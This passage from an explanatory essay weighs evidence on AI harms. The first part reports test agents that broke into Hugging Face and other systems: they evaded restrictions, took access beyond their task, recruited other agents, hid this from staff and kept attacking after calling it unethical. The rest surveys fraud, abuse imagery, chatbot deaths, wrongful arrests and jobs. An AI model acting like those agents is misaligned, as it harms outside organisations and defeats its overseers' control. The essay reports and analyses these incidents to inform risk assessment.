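None of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions. They learned of them because the developers reviewed their own records and reported what they found. The number of known cases therefore depends on how thoroughly companies check their records and how willing they are to disclose what they find, and there are probably others. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, though METR's definition of an incident does not require an outside victim.

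The Indian cases are the most recent confirmed ones. An alarming claim from November has weaker evidence. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* summarises a television interview in which David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said that AI agents had broken into a customer's network, stolen data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified his account, and he did not identify the company. It's unclear who ran the agents. If criminals did, the agents were obeying their operators, which is dangerous for a different reason.

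Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* makes the same distinction about the Indian cases. India's agency also warned of criminals who deliberately use AI tools, and the article argues against treating both as a single story about "rogue AI". It says there is no basis for claiming that the agents in the developers' tests had malicious intent.

### Intent, independence and deaths

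Nothing published so far shows that any of these agents set out to hurt people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but he was talking about the company and not its agents.

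This is only moderately reassuring. The agents harmed Hugging Face without wanting to, because its servers seemed useful, and the argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't require AI to hate people either. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope. Their restraint about sending an email counts slightly in their favour, but they were also ready to continue the attack after calling it unethical, which counts against them.

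No agent achieved lasting independence. All of them ran on computers that OpenAI controlled or paid for, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes one that copied itself elsewhere and kept running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators, and the attack then faded. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs.

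However, the agents operated without effective supervision for nearly two months, from the first internet access in May to the shutdown in July. Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble during that time, but the problem continued because they assumed it was minor. This was not a full loss of control, since the company regained control quickly once it understood what was happening.

Nobody died in any of these incidents, and the reports mention no physical injuries. The only person a model left to die in these tests was the fictional executive.

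### Early warning or careless companies?

OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot". On this reading, the agents showed early forms of several behaviors that a real loss of control would require. They evaded restrictions, acquired access they did not need for their assigned task, recruited others and hid this from humans. Models were also improving quickly, and a more capable group of agents with the same habits might have hidden better and lasted longer.

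The other reading is that the companies ran powerful hacking software carelessly, and that their conduct is the first thing to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The company had instructed its agents to break into software, switched off safeguards, and given them impossible tasks with enormous budgets. It did not monitor chains of thought in these tests, though it did in much of its other work. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The other three developers blame misconfigured tests.

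Both readings are partly right. Carelessness explains how the agents got the opportunity, but not why more than 90% of the established agents on the message board took it, or why a model accidentally connected to the internet would attack a company. But the misconduct was closely tied to the tests and shouldn't be taken as evidence of a general desire for power. Bengio and colleagues list capability, propensity and opportunity as the three conditions for loss of control. The events of July show a good deal of capability, plenty of opportunity, and a propensity to break rules for the sake of a score.

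Testing whether the behaviour disappears under normal precautions could help decide between the two readings. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. That supports the carelessness reading, but even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for large numbers of agents. If one agent in 50 would attack outside systems without precautions, a group of 50,000 would include 1,000 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

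It would also help to know whether agents break out when they have solvable tasks and a safe way to give up. If they almost never do, better tests and training should fix most of the problem, but if they still do, the models have a more basic problem.

The most worrying evidence would be agents that gather power, avoid shutdown or hide from people even when this doesn't help with their task. The July transcripts contain evidence both for and against such behavior. Some agents began collecting access and credentials for the group's general use, and one wrote that it had "diverged" from its original challenge. But when Hugging Face cut them off, some agents wrote that they would wait, and another told the board that its credential no longer worked. None of these transcripts shows an agent fighting the people who were shutting it out.

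The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the serious ones, including what drove the agents and how training produced it. Outsiders can no longer do this fully by themselves for the July attack. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, and METR never had the chance to run experiments on it. Only OpenAI can now decide whether the model is ever tested again in a sealed environment, with solvable tasks and the safeguards on.

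## The record of nearer harms

Agents that break into other people's computers account for a small part of the reported harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, classified 27 as scams and impersonation, 12 as sexual imagery and 11 as agents and cybersecurity. Several agent cases from late July came too late to be included.

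Most of these are nearer harms, meaning they are already happening or need no large advance in AI. Critics of extinction warnings usually treat these harms as the proven dangers. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal from one harm to another, depending on whether anyone has counted the victims and whether AI caused the damage.

### How the databases collect cases

People send media reports to the crowd-sourced AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the case to count, as Booth (2026) explains in TIME. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from the Stanford University institute HAI (2026), gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The editors make the records more reliable, but they work slowly and see mostly English-language reports of prominent cases. They also keep adding incidents from past years, so the totals change.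 The publication Cybernews found 346 incidents when it reviewed the entries for 2025, according to TechRound (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, produces the other main count almost entirely with software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into "incidents", which did harm, "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm, and everything else. Another model writes a summary and merges events that look alike. This method finds many more cases, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are true.

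By mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Some of the hazards are only warnings. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development on 12 September, the monitor recorded the call as two separate hazards, and it added another the next day for Dario Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet. These entries fit the OECD's definition, but they mean that the total partly measures how much executives talk about AI risk and isn't a count of the times AI has hurt someone.

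### Why more reports need not mean more harm

At least 15 of the 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The cluster reflects how Atherton found the incidents. He noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, then searched back through the local news for other incidents. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Other entries in the batch concern events from as far back as 2020.

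Calculating a rate of harm requires a denominator, such as the number of people who use a system. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 of its 10 million users one year and 1,500 of its 30 million users the next. The count has risen by half, but each user's risk has halved. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show whether the risk per user has fallen, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also finds that some themes have gained coverage relative to others, but a theme can lose coverage because reporters are tired of it.

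The counts also give every entry the same weight. Software that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users of the chat platform Discord by mistake has one entry, while two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago have two. Harms spread thinly over many people are the most underrepresented. Only five of the 148 entries are about jobs, prices and similar economic matters, presumably because a company that quietly stops hiring graduates doesn't make the news.

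A survey avoids some of these problems because it asks every organisation the same question and doesn't depend on press coverage. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's count rose by 55%. Among the affected organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Harm therefore probably increased, but at firms that already had trouble. Firms can still miss incidents or keep quiet about them.

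The databases are more useful for showing what kinds of harm exist. According to MIT's classification of cases in the AI Incident Database, about half now involve software for generating images, voices or video, and the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Fraud

The best official figure on fraud comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts victims' complaints to the bureau about online crime. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that this was the first edition with a section on AI. The report recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average, and most of the money went to fake investments.

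Victims can report that a criminal used AI only if they realise it, and a good voice clone works because people don't notice it. The FBI accepts that its figures may be too low for reasons like this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some complaints may also be wrongly counted as AI fraud, because fake investment schemes often advertise "AI trading" but may not use any AI.

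The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives a larger estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group estimates that Americans lost 7.1 times as much to online crime as they reported to the FBI. It seems to have multiplied the $893 million in reported AI fraud by the same factor, since that gives $6.3 billion. This is right only if victims of AI fraud report it as often as victims of other online crime do.

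Criminals certainly use AI, and the $893 million is a decent lower bound on what victims have lost to these crimes. Investment scams were common long before anyone could fake a celebrity's face, so victims would have lost some of that money without AI, but nobody has measured how much.

### Sexual images

AI's role is clearer in abuse imagery, because the software makes the harmful material. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down 12 websites with AI-made pornography of about 1,200 people who had not consented, according to an entry in the OECD monitor. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

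The charity's figure depends on where its analysts look, just as the Kosovo entries depend on where Atherton looked. But better searching is unlikely to explain a more than 250-fold rise, and video generators improved greatly that year.

Of the five harms, fake nude pictures are the one for which it is hardest to argue that AI made no difference. People could make them before with photo-editing software and some skill, but AI has removed the need for skill. Recent entries in the AI Incident Database include allegations that school students in Tasmania and Texas made sexual images of their classmates, which few teenagers could have done convincingly ten years ago. The total number of victims is unknown, since many images circulate only in private chats and some victims never find out.

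### Deaths linked to chatbots

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Atherton groups 11 of the new entries under chatbots and self-harm, violence or other risks to users. Their titles often include "allegedly" or "reportedly", and the allegations differ. One is that OpenAI failed to intervene in the ChatGPT conversations of a Montreal web developer who died by suicide. In other cases, the chatbot allegedly reinforced a delusion or helped plan an attack.

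The best-known lawsuit came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to over a million people a week. The estimate does not show whether talking to ChatGPT made them better or worse.

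Individual cases, however upsetting, can't settle that question. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If AI users matched that average, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have discussed it with a chatbot first. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause about 900 deaths a year, an increase nobody could detect by reading the news. An incident database also wouldn't show the 900 people saved each year if chatbots lowered the rate by 1%.

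To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or randomly assign people to use them. Bengio and colleagues mention signs of increased loneliness in a small share of people who use AI companions, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek one.

The individual cases still matter because the transcripts are unusually good evidence of how the product behaved. If a chatbot discourages a desperate person from telling anyone, its maker has a serious fault to fix, even if no one can prove in court that the conversation caused a death.

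### Wrongful arrests and false accusations

In January 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests that American police made after facial recognition matched the wrong person. More recent entries in the AI Incident Database describe two other alleged cases, involving a crab fisherman in Florida and a woman in Maryland.

Part of the cause is technical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested nearly 200 facial recognition programs in 2019. Many of them gave false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The programs have improved since, but a low error rate can still produce many false matches when police search millions of photographs.

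Human error also contributed because, as with AI-assisted targeting, a person was supposed to check the software's suggestion and didn't do it properly. The Post found that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight with basic checks, such as looking into an alibi. These cases are few but well documented, and the software's part in them is usually clear because police records show where the suspect's name came from. The error rate is much harder to calculate because many police forces don't publish how often they run searches.

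At least one case in public services involves a much larger number. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of benefit fraud, in many cases without human review. When the state later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong. Few harms from automation have such a clear official count. But the system mostly applied fixed rules and did not learn from data as modern AI does, so it is debatable whether the case belongs in a record of AI harm. People lost money either way, but the distinction matters to anyone who uses the case as evidence about newer systems.

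### Jobs

If AI is reducing employment, the job losses may affect more people than the other four harms combined. The best-known evidence comes from payroll records studied by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), they report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

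The 19% is the gap in young workers' employment between exposed occupations and others, not the share of those jobs that AI destroyed. If exposed occupations go from 100 young workers to 90 while others go from 100 to 111, the gap is 19%, although only ten jobs have disappeared. As the study's title makes clear, the finding doesn't apply to workers in general. Bengio and colleagues similarly found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

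The main dispute is about what caused the fall in junior hiring. Many jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, are also jobs that people can do from home. A firm whose staff rarely meet may avoid hiring beginners, because beginners learn much of their work by sitting near experienced colleagues. Remote work became normal shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and it lasted, so it could have reduced junior hiring in much the same occupations and years.

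Researchers can help separate the two explanations by looking at exposed jobs that people can't do from home. The Stanford team did this in the first version of its study, in 2025, and found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. It also compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm equally. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but it could be part of it. Higher interest rates could also have contributed, if firms that needed to save money cut junior office jobs first. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but nobody can yet say how much.

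### How the International AI Safety Report grades the evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven. They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For other risks, especially those that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from models, laboratory studies and theory.

| Risk | Evidence up to the end of 2025 | Main uncertainty |
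|---|---|---|
| Fraud and sexual imagery | Well documented | How common and how severe they are |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI can change beliefs as effectively as human writers; some real use | How far real use will spread |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop people |
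| Jobs | No overall effect; signs of weaker demand for some early-career workers | Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones |
| Human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking | How widespread the effects are |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas | Whether tests miss dangerous abilities |

Fraud certainly happens, but its scale is uncertain. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, sometimes to the nearest percent, but they can't say whether a full loss of control will ever occur.

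The entry on loss of control is also the most out of date. Bengio and colleagues noted that models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Seven months after their evidence ends, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. The break-in fell well short of what the report means by loss of control, but it is evidence from outside the laboratory for one part of the argument.

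### Are the nearer harms proven and the far ones speculative?

This claim is right about extinction. People have used AI to make abuse images, and police have arrested the wrong person because of AI, but no AI has come close to killing everyone.

Both the nearer harms and the takeover scenarios include facts and forecasts, so it is too simple to treat the first as documented and the second as speculative. "Job loss" can refer to the 19% gap, which has been measured, or to mass unemployment, which is a prediction about systems that may not exist yet. "Loss of control" can refer to machines that nobody can stop, but also to the attack that about 700 agents joined without anyone having ordered it. That attack is better documented than the claim that chatbots have raised the suicide rate. Investigators know which servers the agents entered and have read many of the agents' notes, while nobody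 has shown that the suicide rate among chatbot users has changed.

Someone who dismisses the danger from AI agents because the causal chain is incomplete should therefore be just as cautious about attributing deaths to chatbots. And if the July attack counts as a warning although nobody was hurt, it isn't reasonable to ignore the transcripts of chatbots talking to suicidal teenagers because causation is hard to prove.

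Of the five harms, abuse imagery meets the standard most easily, because both the harm and AI's part in it are clear. Fraud comes next, with good evidence that fraudsters use AI but poor evidence of how much more money people lose as a result. The wrongful arrests are well established but few. The change in young people's jobs has been measured well, but its cause is disputed. For chatbot deaths, there are troubling cases but no measurement.

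### Why frequency can't settle priority

Even perfect counts would not show which danger deserves the most attention. Police record far more bicycle thefts than murders, but few people think detectives should give the thefts priority. Multiplying each harm's probability by its size gives an expected loss, but a government deciding what to fund also needs to know how much of that loss it could prevent.

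Suppose it can afford one of two programmes. All the figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Programme against a nearer harm | Programme against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the harm occurs | 2,000 a year | 8 billion |
| Probability per year | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 80,000 |
| Share that the programme prevents | 25% | 1% |
| Expected lives saved per year | 500 | 800 |

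The extinction programme saves more lives in expectation, even though it addresses something that has never happened and would remove only 1% of the risk. But this result depends heavily on the assumed probability of extinction and the share of the risk prevented. If the probability is one in a million and the programme prevents 0.1% of the risk, it saves 8 expected lives a year. If the probability is one in a thousand and the programme prevents 10%, it saves 800,000. Informed people could defend figures at either end. The estimate of 500 lives for the other programme might be wrong by a factor of two or three, and a government could check it after a few years by counting deaths.

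The most common objection to such calculations is that tiny, unstable probabilities shouldn't dominate decisions. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you a thousandfold tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, so he raises the offer to a million times, then a trillion. If you decide by multiplying the promised reward by a fixed probability that he is honest, he can always name a reward large enough to make you hand over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone who predicted a terrible enough disaster could claim the whole safety budget.

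The objection is strong against made-up probabilities but weaker if the risk isn't tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 260, a risk large enough that a surgeon would mention it before an operation.

But such estimates are unstable. The college graduates' answers fell by a factor of about a million when researchers changed the form of the question. A similar drop in a 5% estimate would reduce the expected deaths from 400 million to about 400. Because the answer depends so heavily on how the question is asked, neither estimate is enough on its own to support a calculation of expected deaths.

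Small probabilities can be useful. American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below about one in 10,000 a year, and they take such estimates seriously because engineers build them from the failure records of pumps, valves and power supplies. No comparable records exist for extinction caused by AI. Early records do exist for some of the steps that could lead to it, such as how often AI agents leave the systems they are supposed to stay in and how often monitoring catches them. A programme that reduced the first rate or raised the second could at least show that it had had an effect.
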